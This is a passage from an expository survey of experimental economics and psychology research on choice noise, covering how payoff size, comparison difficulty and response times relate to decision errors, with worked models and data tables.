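| Rare events, percentages | 11% | 8% | 4 points | 47% |
| Rare events, counts | 25% | 33% | 18 points | 52% |
| Cards, numbers and colors | 19% | 14% | 3 points | 30% |
| Cards, drinking age | 59% | 62% | 14 points | 28% |

Only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. In a sixth task, students estimated quantities after seeing an irrelevant number. Each extra unit in that number raised their estimates by about half a unit with either bonus.

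The students did try harder for the large bonus, spending 39% longer on each question over all six tasks, an average of 72 extra seconds. But among students with the same bonus, an extra minute was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. Students spent no more time with the small bonus than with the flat payment, although that comparison is weaker because the flat payment always came first. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 researchers and students of experimental economics to predict the results. These forecasters expected performance to be about 25% better with the large bonus than with the small one.

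### Why biases and random errors respond differently

A person who solves the mammogram problem with the wrong method will usually get the same wrong answer when they check it. In the choice models, they assign the higher value to the wrong answer, so less noise makes them choose it more consistently. Someone who chooses the wrong one of two answers 73% of the time would choose it 98% of the time if their precision were four times higher.

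Random errors are different because they tend to cancel out. Suppose a person compares two clouds of dots, and the error in each look is independent. Averaging four looks halves the noise. A person who is right 76% of the time after one look would be right 92% of the time after four.

Even then, each extra bit of effort helps less than the last. If the same person looked for only 40% longer, as the students in Nairobi did with their problems, their accuracy would rise from 76% to about 80%. So even when effort improves accuracy, a hundredfold increase in the reward may reduce errors only slightly if it prompts so little extra effort.

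Enke and colleagues argue that their results cast doubt on theories that explain biases by rational inattention. The results are strong evidence against a theory in which people would avoid these mistakes if they thought a little longer. They are much weaker evidence about choice noise, because the researchers chose the tasks because people make systematic errors on them. Distrusting one's first answer is most likely to help on the Cognitive Reflection Test. A ball for 10 shillings and a bat for 110 add up to 120, not 110, so anyone who checks the total will see the mistake and can then solve the problem with simple arithmetic. The mammogram problem has no similarly simple check for the mistake.

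Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth found a similar pattern over many more tasks in their 1999 review of 74 experiments. Most often, pay had no effect on average performance. Higher pay did usually reduce the variation in people's answers, as we would expect if it reduced noise but not bias. It improved average performance mostly in judgment tasks where more effort leads to better answers. Enke and colleagues quote the review's conclusion that "no replicated study has made rationality violations disappear purely by raising incentives."

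Effort therefore reduces errors mainly when people know how to find the answer and haven't yet done all they can, as when counting balls without a time limit. It does little for people who lack the right method or who already see as well as they can. Very large rewards can even make performance worse. Dan Ariely and colleagues reported in 2009 that people often did worse at tasks such as throwing darts or memorizing sequences when a large sum depended on it.

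### Multiplying the payoffs of a game

Richard McKelvey, Thomas Palfrey and Roberto Weber tested the effect of multiplying payoffs in an experiment published in 2000. Participants played games in which two players each choose between two actions, and one player wants the choices to match while the other wants them to differ. The researchers fitted a model in which both players choose according to a logit rule and take each other's errors into account.

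When researchers multiplied all the payoffs in a game by four, the fitted precision fell from 5.38 to 1.97. It should have stayed at 5.38 if noise were a constant amount of money, and fallen to a quarter of that, or 1.35, if people had played exactly as before. The result is much closer to 1.35. The choice shares barely changed, and none of the four payoff effects that the model predicted was statistically significant.

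Multiplying each precision by the size of the payoffs gives people's sensitivity to the game as a whole. This sensitivity rose from 5.38 to 7.88 ($4 \times 1.97$), an increase of 46%, whereas constant noise predicts an increase of 300%. In an ordinary choice, a 46% increase would raise accuracy from 73% to 81%, and a 300% increase would raise it to 98%.

This is hard to measure in a game, however, because the value of each action depends on what the other player does. Suppose the first player wins 9 points if both choose left and 1 point if both choose right, and the second player wins 1 point if they choose differently. With a precision of 1, the model predicts that the first player chooses left 89% of the time. With a precision of 4, it predicts only 74%. The first player has become more careful, but so has the second, who now avoids left so often that left's advantage for the first player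 shrinks from 2.1 points to about 0.3. A change in noise can therefore have little visible effect on choice shares in games, or move them in an unexpected direction. The fitted precision accounts for this only if players anticipate each other's errors as the model assumes. Enke and colleagues also note that in other games, higher stakes have often brought people closer to equilibrium play.

### When larger payoffs change what people prefer

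In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) had participants make ten choices between a safe lottery that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize was the same in both lotteries and rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would choose the safe lottery four times and then switch to the risky one. The researchers then multiplied all the amounts by 20, 50 or 90, using real money in some cases and hypothetical money in others.

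With real money, the average number of safe choices rose from 5.2 to 6.0 when payoffs were 20 times larger, to 6.8 at 50 times and to 7.2 at 90 times. Only 19 people faced the 50-fold payoffs and 18 the 90-fold ones. When the larger amounts were hypothetical, the average stayed between 4.9 and 5.3.

Lower noise alone doesn't explain this shift. In the sixth choice, with a 60% chance of the higher prize, about 40% of people preferred the safe lottery at the original payoffs and about 62% at 20 times those payoffs, judging by how many safe choices each person made. If everyone is equally noisy and their preferences stay the same, less noise moves the shares away from 50%, so the 40% share should have fallen. It rose above 50% instead, so people must have become more cautious.

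Holt and Laury fitted a ratio rule to the choices at all four payoff levels. Their noise parameter, 0.134, corresponds to an exponent of about 7.5. Someone with this exponent picks an option with 10% more expected utility than the alternative 67% of the time, however large the payoffs are. In the model, stakes therefore affect choices only through the utility function. That function implies that risk aversion rises from about 0.3 for a payoff of $2 to 1.2 for one of $180, on the previous section's scale, where zero means caring only about averages.

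This model closely matched most of the average choices, so the data can be explained without assuming that noise changes with the stakes. But Holt and Laury used a single noise parameter for all payoff levels, so they did not test whether it changes. The parameter reflects differences between people as well as errors. It fell to 0.110 when Holt and Laury left out everyone who had switched back from the risky lottery to the safe one.

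Switching back from the risky lottery is a more direct sign of noise, because that lottery becomes relatively more attractive with every choice. In the first round, at the original payoffs, 28 of 212 people switched back (13%), compared with 14 (6.6%) in the last round at the same payoffs. With real payoffs 50 or 90 times larger, the rate was about 5.5%, which would be two of 37 people. Practice may have halved the inconsistency. Any further effect of large payoffs was too small to detect with so few people. Having some real payment may matter more than its size. When the large payoffs were hypothetical, between 8% and 10% of people switched back. The only two people who chose a certain $40 over a certain $77 were also choosing between hypothetical amounts.

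A weakness of this design was that nearly everyone faced the small payoffs before the large ones. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues raised this problem in a 2005 comment, also titled *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, and Holt and Laury replied with new data that avoided it. In *Pay Few Subjects but Pay Them Well*, March, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2016) count both publications among the evidence that larger payoffs make people more cautious in this task.

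March and colleagues also used the task to separate lapses from noise in valuing the lotteries. Only five of their 3,582 online participants received real payment. In two laboratory groups of 60, four people received payment in one and 20 in the other, with amounts a fifth as large in the second. Lapses were more common online than in either laboratory group. Low stakes could be the reason, since the expected payment per person was roughly 17 euro cents online and 8 euros in the laboratory. But people at home are also easier to distract, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The laboratory groups had about the same lapse rate, but comparing them doesn't test the effect of stakes because their expected payments were equal.

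### Larger prizes and the Allais paradox

If violations of expected utility theory came from carelessness, they should become rarer as the stakes rise. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Real is Hypothetical?* with 955 students in Kenya, using a problem that the economist Maurice Allais designed in 1953. The first question offers a choice between an amount $X$ for certain and a lottery with an 89% chance of $X$, a 10% chance of $5X$ and a 1% chance of nothing. The second offers a choice between an 11% chance of $X$ and a 10% chance of $5X$.

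If the utility of winning nothing is zero, the safer option's advantage in expected utility is the same in both questions:

$$0.11\,u(X) - 0.10\,u(5X).$$

Expected utility with constant added noise therefore predicts the same choice shares in both. This makes the problem a better test than the common ratio effect, which additive noise alone can produce.

With real money, each student answered only one of the questions, so Gneezy and colleagues compared groups. $X$ was either 100 or 10,000 shillings, and the largest prize was worth four to five months of income. The share of students who chose the safer option was:

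| Payoffs | First question | Second question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, small | 14.8% | 5.1% | 9.8 points |
| Real, large | 56.0% | 31.8% | 24.1 points |
| Hypothetical, small | 27.5% | 10.6% | 16.9 points |
| Hypothetical, large | 47.8% | 17.0% | 30.8 points |

When the real stakes were 100 times higher, students took longer to decide (184 seconds on average instead of 155), and violations of expected utility more than doubled, from 9.8 to 24.1 percentage points ($p = 0.024$). Gneezy and colleagues argue that less noise can't explain this. Random errors push shares toward 50%, so less noise should have moved the lower-stakes shares of 14.8% and 5.1% closer to zero, but both rose.

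This argument assumes that the two questions are equally noisy. If the first were harder, noise could explain the difference at low stakes, where both shares are well below half. Unequal noise could not explain the difference at high stakes if most people truly preferred the safer option in the first question and the riskier one in the second. But 56% of 159 people is not reliably more than half, so the evidence against unequal noise is suggestive at best. The evidence that large payoffs changed people's preferences is much stronger.

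Students in Kenya who imagined payoffs 100 times larger chose more cautiously, but Holt and Laury's participants hardly reacted to hypothetical increases. One possible reason is that Holt and Laury's participants had just made the same ten choices for small amounts and may have repeated their answers, whereas each student in Kenya saw only one level of payoffs. Gneezy and colleagues found that people's choices about large hypothetical payoffs predicted choices about large real payoffs better than choices about small real payoffs did, though people still underestimated how cautious they would be. In the second question, 17% chose the safer option when the large prizes were imaginary, and 32% did when they were real.

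## Difficulty: errors when the value gap is held fixed

Multiplying payoffs changes the value gap, and sometimes people's preferences too. An experimenter can also leave the gap alone and make the options harder to compare. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Edward Russo did this in 1969, when they asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. The inmates compared one rectangle with each of two slightly smaller ones, which had equal areas but different shapes. They chose wrongly 15% of the time when the rectangles being compared had similar shapes and 33% of the time when the shapes were very different, even though the difference in area was the same.

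No model with a single precision can produce this result. When the inmates compared the two equal rectangles, they chose each half the time, so such a model predicts that they would choose the larger rectangle equally often over either one. Inferring the value gaps from the choice shares with a logit would give 1.73 for the similar pair and 0.71 for the dissimilar pair.

Preferences can behave in the same way. In an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. A shopkeeper then brings out an identical bicycle with a bell. The child would always take the bicycle with the bell over the one without, but still can't decide between it and the pony. If noise were the same for every pair, the bell would settle both choices.

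### Dividing the gap by a distance

He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility*, study a model that allows for this, which the psychologist Henry Halff proposed in 1976. The probability of choosing option $i$ over option $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = F\left(\frac{v_i - v_j}{d(i,j)}\right),$$

where $d(i,j)$ is a distance between the options. A larger distance makes the comparison harder and moves the probability toward 50%. The distance has to work like one on a map. It is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third option can't be shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality).

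Such distances can arise when the errors for two options are correlated. Someone who overestimates tall, thin rectangles will overestimate two of them by similar amounts, so the errors largely cancel when the two are compared. If the errors are normally distributed, the distance is the standard deviation of the difference between them. If the errors for the differently shaped rectangles were independent, a correlation of 0.82 between the errors for the similar ones would account for both of Tversky and Russo's figures. Contextual utility also has this form, because it divides the value gap by the range of outcomes.

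He and Natenzon prove that the model has a single testable implication, called moderate transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must beat C more often than the smaller of those two rates, unless all three rates are equal. For example, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 80%, moderate transitivity requires A to beat C more than 60% of the time. Models with one value per option and a single precision require more than 80%, and the logit predicts 86%.

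This property follows from the triangle inequality. If A and B have a gap of 1 and a distance of 2, and B and C have a gap of 3 and a distance of 2, the ratios of gap to distance are 0.5 and 1.5. The gap between A and C is 4 and the distance is at most 4, so their ratio is at least 1, which is larger than 0.5, the smaller of the other two.

The rectangles satisfy moderate transitivity but not the stricter condition, and He and Natenzon give other examples of this pattern. In a 2012 experiment by Alireza Soltani and colleagues, 21 students chose between a safer lottery and a riskier one that the researchers had adjusted until each student was about indifferent. The students chose a third lottery, which dominated the safer one, 95% of the time over the safer one but only 78% of the time over the riskier one. Female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls, also show the pattern. They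 preferred call B to A 63% of the time and A to C 84% of the time, but B to C only 69% of the time.

Moderate transitivity is a fairly demanding condition, but we can infer little from it about the size of the value gaps. In their proof, He and Natenzon take any finite set of choices that meets the condition and build a model in which the values are 1, 2, 3 and so on in order of preference. They then set the distances between options to match the choice rates. If A beats B 51% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time, the two value gaps could still be equal, with B and C much closer together than A and B. To learn anything about the size of the gaps, we need a separate measure of the distances.

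### Adding up advantages and disadvantages

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, calculate the distance from the features of the options. They propose that a comparison is difficult when large advantages have to be weighed against large disadvantages. If $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the values of attribute $k$ in the two options, the ease of comparison depends on

$$R = \frac{\left|\sum_k (x_k - y_k)\right|}{\sum_k |x_k - y_k|}.$$

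The top is the value gap. The bottom adds up the differences without letting them cancel. Two pairs with the same gap can then have very different ratios:

| Pair | Differences | Gap | Distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) and (4, 2) | +1, +1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (10, 1) and (3, 6) | +7, −5 | 2 | 12 | 1/6 |

The first option in the top row dominates because it is better on both attributes, so the ratio takes its highest possible value. In the bottom row, a disadvantage of 5 partly offsets an advantage of 7. Options that are good in different ways, such as an accurate AI answer and a well-written one, are hard to compare in this sense.

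To turn the ratio into a choice probability, Shubatt and Yang use a curve with two parameters. With $\delta$ as the lapse rate, the better option wins with probability

$$1 - \frac{\delta}{2} - \frac{1-\delta}{2}(1-R)^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ controls the curvature. If $\delta$ is 4% and $\gamma$ is 1, people choose the better option 98% of the time in the first pair and 58% of the time in the second. An additive logit would predict the same accuracy for both.

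In this model, as in the additive logit, adding 90 to the same attribute of both options doesn't change the choice probabilities. Multiplying every attribute by ten doesn't change them either, as in the ratio rule. The probabilities depend on the ratio of the advantages to the disadvantages, which is 7 to 5 in the second pair.

If the options have only one attribute, the ratio is always 1, so the only errors the model predicts are lapses. That seems right for $22 against $20 but is clearly wrong for line lengths, since Duffy and Smith's participants picked a 240-pixel line over a 239-pixel one only 51% of the time. The model assumes that people see each attribute accurately and have trouble only when they combine them.

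For lotteries, Shubatt and Yang line up the outcomes from best to worst and compare them percentile by percentile. If $x(q)$ and $y(q)$ are the utilities of the outcomes at percentile $q$, the distance is

$$\int_0^1 |x(q) - y(q)|\,dq.$$

*Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity* (Enke and Shubatt, 2023) compares an 80% chance of $20 with each of two alternatives, a 70% chance of $21 and a 21% chance of $70. Both alternatives are worth $14.70 on average, $1.30 less than the first lottery. Against the 70% chance of $21, the first lottery pays $1 less in the best 70% of cases and $20 more in the next 10%. Averaged over all cases, these differences are $0.70 and $2, so the ratio of the value gap to their sum is 1.30/2.70, or 0.48. Against the 21% chance of $70, the first lottery pays $50 less in the best 21% of cases and $20 more in the next 59%. These differences average $10.50 and $11.80, so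 the ratio is only 0.06.

For delayed payments, the model compares how much each option has paid in total by every date. If $M_x(t)$ and $M_y(t)$ are these running totals and $\rho$ is the discount factor, the distance is

$$\ln(1/\rho)\int_0^\infty |M_x(t) - M_y(t)|\,\rho^t\,dt.$$

Suppose a dollar in a year is worth 80 cents today. Then $60 in 61 days and $113 in three years are both worth about $58 today, $19 more than $40 in 60 days. The $60 arrives only one day after the $40, a disadvantage worth 2 cents, so its ratio is almost 1. Compared with the $40, the $113 has an advantage worth $37 because it is larger and a disadvantage worth $18 because it arrives later, so its ratio is 19/(37 + 18), or about 0.35.

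### Phone plans, lotteries and delayed payments

Shubatt and Yang tested the measure in all three settings. In the first, people recruited online were told how much data an imaginary customer used and chose a phone plan for that customer. The plans had two to four kinds of fee, and the cheaper plan was the right answer. Choosing it raised the possible bonus by $4.78 on average. In the second, people chose between payments of $1 to $40 at delays of up to two years. Each person made 50 choices and saw some of the problems twice. Together, the participants made more than 66,000 decisions. For lotteries, Shubatt and Yang used over a million decisions from earlier experiments.

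In every setting, people contradicted themselves more often when the ratio was low. The 2026 revision of the paper reports these results:

| Choices | Problems | Changed answers, highest to lowest ratio | Variance explained by the model | Variance explained by the best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone plans | 662 | 5% to over 20% | 36% | 34% |
| Lotteries | nearly 10,000 | 16% to nearly 30% | 72% | 59% |
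| Delayed payments | 1,097 | 5% to about 20% | 89% | 79% |

The explained variance is the variance across problems in how often people chose each option. The rival models change how people value the options. For example, the best rival for lotteries was prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains. Shubatt and Yang gave all the rivals logit errors with a single precision, so their model's lead is stronger evidence that noise varies between problems than that people's preferences are standard. For phone plans, combining their model with its best rival raised the explained variance to 42%, which suggests that each explains some variance that the other doesn't.

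Shubatt and Yang also trained a neural network on the same problems to estimate how much of the variation any model could predict. Their own model captured over 90% of this predictable variation for lotteries and delayed payments, and 70% for phone plans. For phone plans, other distance measures fitted about equally well overall, but they predicted violations of dominance that are strongly inconsistent with the data. Straight-line distance is one example. An option worth 4 more on one attribute and equal on the rest dominates, and its ratio of value gap to distance is 4/4. An option with differences of −1, +2 and +3 has the same value gap but a straight-line distance of only 3.7, so the model would treat this tradeoff as the easier choice.

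The phone plans provide the cleanest evidence, because Shubatt and Yang knew the exact value gap. The error rate fell by 26 percentage points as the ratio went from 0 to 1. After controlling for the ratio, they found that the effect of the gap itself rounded to zero. The gap still matters as the ratio's numerator, but how easily a person spots a $5 saving seems to depend on how many other differences they must weigh to find it.

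But some of these errors are probably not noise. At a ratio of 0.5, the fitted lines imply that people made errors about 19% of the time and that about 17% changed their answer when they saw the problem again. If everyone had a 19% chance of making an error each time, independent of their earlier answer, 31% would change their answer, so many people must have made the same mistake twice. They may have used the same shortcut or remembered what they chose, or some people may have been much worse at the task than others.

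### An index built from questions with right answers

Enke and Shubatt started without a theory of what makes lotteries hard to compare. They showed 1,148 people sets of lotteries, usually pairs, and asked which lottery would pay more on average if a computer ran each one 100,000 times. A correct answer could earn $10 however large the gap between the average payoffs was, so people had no reason to try harder on some questions than on others. The average error rate across 2,220 problems was 27%.

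Enke and Shubatt then looked for features of the problems that predicted errors. They used a statistical procedure to narrow down 46 candidates, then built a simpler index by hand from the results. Errors were more common when neither lottery dominated the other, when payoffs were larger, when there were more possible outcomes, and when the lotteries involved losses or uncertain probabilities. The most important feature was what they call excess dissimilarity, which is the percentile-by-percentile distance between the lotteries minus the gap in their expected values. In the example with the 80% chance of $20, excess dissimilarity is $1.40 when the other lottery is a 70% chance of $21, and $21 when it is a 21% chance of $70. On its own, this feature explained more than three times as much of the predictable variation in errors as the gap in expected value did.

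The index mostly predicts errors, and there is little sign that people dislike complex lotteries in general. When one option was a sure payment, people chose complex lotteries less often than simpler ones if the lottery was the right answer (a correlation of −0.42), and more often if it was the wrong one (0.46). Across all such problems, the correlation was zero.

Enke and Shubatt next applied the index to ordinary choices, in which people pick the lottery they would rather have. They used about one million decisions on nearly 11,000 problems, most of them from a 2021 study by Joshua Peterson and colleagues. Two of the problems show how much difficulty can vary. In one, people could take $25 for sure or a lottery that paid $18 with a 99% chance and $33 otherwise. In the other, they could take $26 for sure or a lottery that paid $8 with a 75% chance and $52 otherwise. The sure amount was about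 $7 more than the lottery's average payout in both problems, but 9% of people chose the first lottery and 42% chose the second. Enke and Shubatt acknowledge that they picked such examples to make the point, but the pattern held across the whole collection. The share of people who changed their answer at least once in five repetitions rose by 35 percentage points from the simplest problems to the most complex.

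### Does difficulty matter more than the value gap?

Enke and Shubatt conclude that complexity explains more of people's estimated errors than closeness to indifference does. They compared the two using three signs of error. The table gives the share of variation between problems that each measure explains:

| Sign of error | Complexity index | Gap in expected value | Gap in estimated subjective value |
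|---|---|---|---|
| Changing one's answer in five repetitions | 30% | 2% | 3% |
| Going against estimated preferences | 36% | 11% | 20% |
| Saying that one is unsure | 24% | 0% | 0% |

The second row depends heavily on a model of what people value, because Enke and Shubatt counted a choice as an error if it went against a prospect theory model fitted to the data. But people differ in their attitudes to risk, and those differences matter most when lotteries are dissimilar. Suppose utility is a power of money. Only someone with an exponent above 2.7 would prefer a 70% chance of $21 to an 80% chance of $20, and almost nobody is that fond of risk. But anyone with an exponent above 1.07 would prefer a 21% chance of $70 to the same 80% chance of $20. A slightly risk-seeking person who never made a mistake would therefore appear to make errors only on the dissimilar pair. Shubatt and Yang partly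 answer this objection. When they estimated preferences separately for each person, their ratio predicted departures from those preferences about as well.

Estimating preferences is also harder when noise varies between problems. Enke and Shubatt took 2,678 problems with a sure payment and no losses, and fitted the same utility function to two groups of them. Where the lottery had the higher expected value, the estimated exponent was 0.77, which implies risk aversion. Where the lottery had the lower expected value, it was 1.04, which implies slight risk seeking. Difficulty pushes choices toward 50%, so people take good lotteries too rarely and bad ones too often, and estimates that assume constant noise attribute both errors to preferences. Enke and Shubatt suggest that this could also make people look more risk-averse as payoffs grow. This effect can't account for all of Holt and Laury's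 results, though, because the share choosing the safe lottery in their sixth question rose from below 50% to above it.

The first row of the table is more convincing, because we can observe whether people changed their answers without knowing what they value. The gap in subjective value is still estimated from a model, though, and a badly measured gap will explain too little of the inconsistency. If the measurement error is random, the true gap could explain as much as the index only if the estimated gap captured just a tenth of the true gap's variation. That seems unlikely, although the comparison also assumes that inconsistency falls linearly as the gap grows. A person whose attitude to risk changes from moment to moment would also switch more often between dissimilar lotteries, even if they didn't find the comparison difficult.

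Neither problem affects the tasks with right answers, where the gap is known exactly and risk attitudes shouldn't matter. In those tasks, difficulty still predicted errors much better than the gap did. The size of that advantage depends on the problems the researchers chose, because a variable explains more when it varies more. If the gaps ranged from $1 to $100 and the problems were similarly difficult, the gap would probably predict errors better.

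Researchers can ask people for values instead of estimating them from choices, but difficulty distorts stated values too. In another of Shubatt and Yang's experiments, 151 people considered lotteries such as a 94% chance of $4.75 and a 19% chance of $23.50, which have the same expected value. They usually chose the safer kind, but on average stated a higher price for the riskier kind. When they instead stated what chance of winning $24 would be equally good, they gave higher chances for the safer kind. Shubatt and Yang explain this by supposing that people who are unsure give answers near the middle of the scale. On this account, the riskier lottery is hard to compare with sums of money, so people raise their prices for it toward the middle of the range from zero to $23.50. Consistent with this, people reported 56% more uncertainty about the riskier lotteries than about the safer ones when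 stating prices, and 16% less when stating chances.

A lottery can be hard to value but easy to compare with another. Principi (2026), in *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity*, proposes measuring a single lottery's complexity by its average distance from the closest sure outcome. In dollars, that distance is 29 cents for the 94% chance of $4.75 and $4.47 for the 19% chance of $23.50. But the second lottery is easy to compare with a 19% chance of $24, which dominates it. Principi's measure is therefore better suited to predicting noise in stated values than in choices between two lotteries.

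### The same numbers in a different order

In *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, Mezzadri and Woodford changed the difficulty of a choice without changing either option. Their 112 participants watched seven pairs of numbers flash by, one pair at a time, then decided whether the left or right numbers had the higher average and earned points according to the difference. In the hard trials, each side had one number from each of seven ranges between 12 and 88. Sometimes the two numbers in a pair came from the same range, and sometimes the researchers shifted one side by one or two ranges, so most pairs contained quite different numbers.

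A shorter version shows the effect of the shift. Suppose the left numbers are 20, 50 and 80 and the right numbers are 23, 53 and 77, so the right total is 3 higher. If the pairs are 20 and 23, 50 and 53, and 80 and 77, the absolute differences add up to 9, and Shubatt and Yang's ratio is 3/9, or 1/3. If the pairs are 20 and 77, 50 and 23, and 80 and 53, the absolute differences add up to 111, and the ratio is 3/111, or 1/37.

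People were right 74% of the time when the paired numbers were close and 52–53% of the time when they were not. Each side had the same numbers in both cases, so no model that values each option separately and then compares the totals can explain the difference. Showing each pair for 0.9 seconds instead of 0.5 did not significantly change accuracy.

Noise that grows with the differences between paired numbers would produce this result, but so would a consistent mistake: some people may give too little weight to large differences. In the extreme case, they choose whichever side has the larger number in more pairs. In the second arrangement above, that is the left side, which has the larger number in two of the three pairs, so these people would always wrongly choose it.

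Mezzadri and Woodford fitted both kinds of model to each of the 106 participants who did well enough on easy trials. Unequal weighting fitted 55–60% of people best, and variable noise fitted 30–40%. When the researchers added models that combined the two, the combined models fitted most people best. The participants fell into two groups of about equal size, and in one group nearly everyone gave too little weight to large differences.

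For people in that group, accuracy close to 50% doesn't mean they were guessing. Someone who always follows the majority of pairs is right whenever the majority points to the higher average and wrong whenever it doesn't. A logit fitted to the difference between the averages would give this person a precision near zero, even though their choices are entirely predictable.

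## Decision time: what the process of choosing reveals about noise

Someone who picks the better option only 60% of the time may face a small value gap, find the options hard to compare, or not be trying. The choice share alone doesn't show which. But people who aren't trying usually answer quickly, while people who struggle with a close or difficult choice take longer.

### Accumulating evidence up to a threshold

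The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, describes a choice as the accumulation of noisy evidence. In a simplified version, a person looks repeatedly at two clouds of dots. Each look favors the larger cloud with probability $q$, independently of the others, and the person chooses whichever cloud first gets ahead by $k$ looks.

To find out how often they are right, take any sequence of looks that ends with the larger cloud $k$ ahead, and reverse every look in it. The reversed sequence ends in the wrong choice. The original has $k$ more looks in favor of the larger cloud than against it, so it is $(q/(1-q))^k$ times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every sequence, so it is also the odds of a correct choice:

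$$\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^k.$$

If $q$ is 0.6, a person who decides after one look is right 60% of the time. Waiting for a lead of three raises this to 77% but takes about 8 looks on average. A lead of five raises it to 88% and takes about 19 looks.

In the full model, evidence arrives continuously. The running total $Z$ starts at zero and changes by

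$$dZ = \mu\,dt + \sigma\,dW,$$

where the drift rate $\mu$ is the average speed at which evidence builds up for the better option, and $\sigma\,dW$ is random noise. The person chooses the better option if the total reaches $B$ and the worse one if it reaches $-B$. With many tiny looks instead of a few large ones, each unit of evidence contributes $2\mu/\sigma^2$ to the log odds, so a threshold of $B$ gives log odds of $2\mu B/\sigma^2$. Researchers usually set $\sigma$ to 1, which fixes the unit of evidence. If the drift rate is proportional to the value gap, $\mu = c(v_i - v_j)$, then

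$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(v_i - v_j)}}, \qquad \beta = 2cB.$$

This is the logit again, with precision $2cB$, where $c$ is the quality of the evidence and $B$ is the height of the threshold.

The two factors have opposite effects on time. When the person stops, the total is $B$ with probability $P$ and $-B$ otherwise, so it averages $B(2P-1)$. It grows by $\mu$ per second on average, so the mean decision time is $B(2P-1)/\mu$. For example:

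| Case | Drift rate | Threshold | Correct | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 s |
| Larger gap or easier comparison | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| More caution | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 s |

Accuracy rises to 88% with either more caution or better evidence, but the cautious person takes four times as long as the person with better evidence. Response times can therefore show whether errors come from haste, but not whether they come from a small value difference or a difficult comparison, because both lower the drift rate.

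The simple version predicts that right and wrong choices take equally long, since every correct sequence has a wrong mirror image of the same length, but in most experiments errors are slower. One fix is to let the threshold fall over time. This is also a sensible strategy, because someone who still has no clear lead after a long time probably faces two nearly equal options and has little to gain from continuing. With a falling threshold, the choice probabilities are no longer exactly logistic.

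### Putting a price on each second

If people choose their own thresholds, they should lower them when time is expensive. *Risky Decisions and the Opportunity Cost of Time* (Hausfeld and Resnjanskij, 2018) tested this with 112 students in Konstanz. Each student made 180 choices between two lotteries, with up to 15 seconds for each. They had €3 in a time account in every round, and each second of thinking cost them nothing, 10 cents, 30 cents or €1, depending on their group.

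The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model to each group. The distance between the thresholds in this table is $2B$, so multiplying it by the drift rate gives the log odds of a correct choice:

| Cost per second | Average time | Distance between thresholds | Drift rate | Correct, according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.05 s | 2.73 | 0.35 | 72% |
| 10 cents | 1.77 s | 1.70 | 0.42 | 67% |
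| 30 cents | 1.70 s | 1.60 | 0.48 | 68% |
| €1 | 1.30 s | 1.34 | 0.40 | 63% |

At €1 per second, the distance between the thresholds was half what it was when time was free, while the drift rate was not significantly different. Precision fell by 44%, although the lotteries were the same. The average times include reading the screen and moving the mouse, which took about a second according to the model, so the time spent weighing the lotteries fell more steeply, from about 1.7 seconds to 0.4.

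Using only the differences in decision time that came from the price of a second, Hausfeld and Resnjanskij found that an extra second raised the chance of picking the better lottery by 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points. In a simple comparison of fast and slow choices, each extra second went with a 1.4 point *lower* chance, because close pairs both take longer and lead to more errors. The same problem could affect the experiment in Nairobi, where students who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one point more likely to get it right. If they spent longer on the questions they found harder, that comparison understates the benefit of the extra minute.

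The estimate assumes that the price affected accuracy only by changing how long people thought. If people also concentrated harder when time was expensive, as the higher drift rate at 30 cents suggests, an extra second improves accuracy more than the estimate implies. Each price was also used in only one session, so any other difference between the four sessions would count as an effect of the price. The researchers also had to estimate which lottery was better for each student from that student's choices. As in Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani's simulation, this makes noisy people look more accurate than they are, so it probably hides some of the accuracy lost by deciding quickly.

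### How much a response time says about the gap

In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Wenqian Xing reanalyzed an experiment by Tavares and colleagues in which the gap between the options was known exactly. The 25 participants made 31,854 choices in total, each time picking which of two tilted bars was closer in angle to a target. The difference between the bars ranged from zero to three steps.

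On average, people took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Spending the most time on the least important choices can be rational, because people don't know how close the options are until they have compared them, and because, as Hausfeld and Resnjanskij note, a smaller gap makes a choice harder as well as less important.

The participants' precision varied sixfold, from 0.45 to 2.70 per step. The most precise participant was right about 94% of the time at a gap of one step, while the least precise was right only about 79% of the time even at a gap of three steps. Anyone who pooled their answers, or assumed they were equally precise, would misjudge the gaps each person faced.

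Xing measured the information in a single trial in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer to the target. It carried only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap, while a response time carried 0.035 bits about it.

The 0.0001 bits from a single choice follow from the design. Large gaps favored the left bar as often as the right one, so people chose each side about half the time at every gap size, and a choice could reveal almost nothing about the size. The 0.035 bits from a response time are a real finding, but the amount is small. Identifying one of four equally common sizes takes two bits, so it would take dozens of response times to be sure.

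A second choice on the same pair would reveal more about the size of the gap than a response time does. If people follow the average curve, with a precision of 1.14 per step, two independent choices agree half the time when the bars are tied and 94% of the time at a gap of three. Knowing whether they agree then provides about 0.1 bits of information about the gap, roughly three times as much as a response time. Response times are still useful when each question is asked only once, since recording them takes almost no extra effort.

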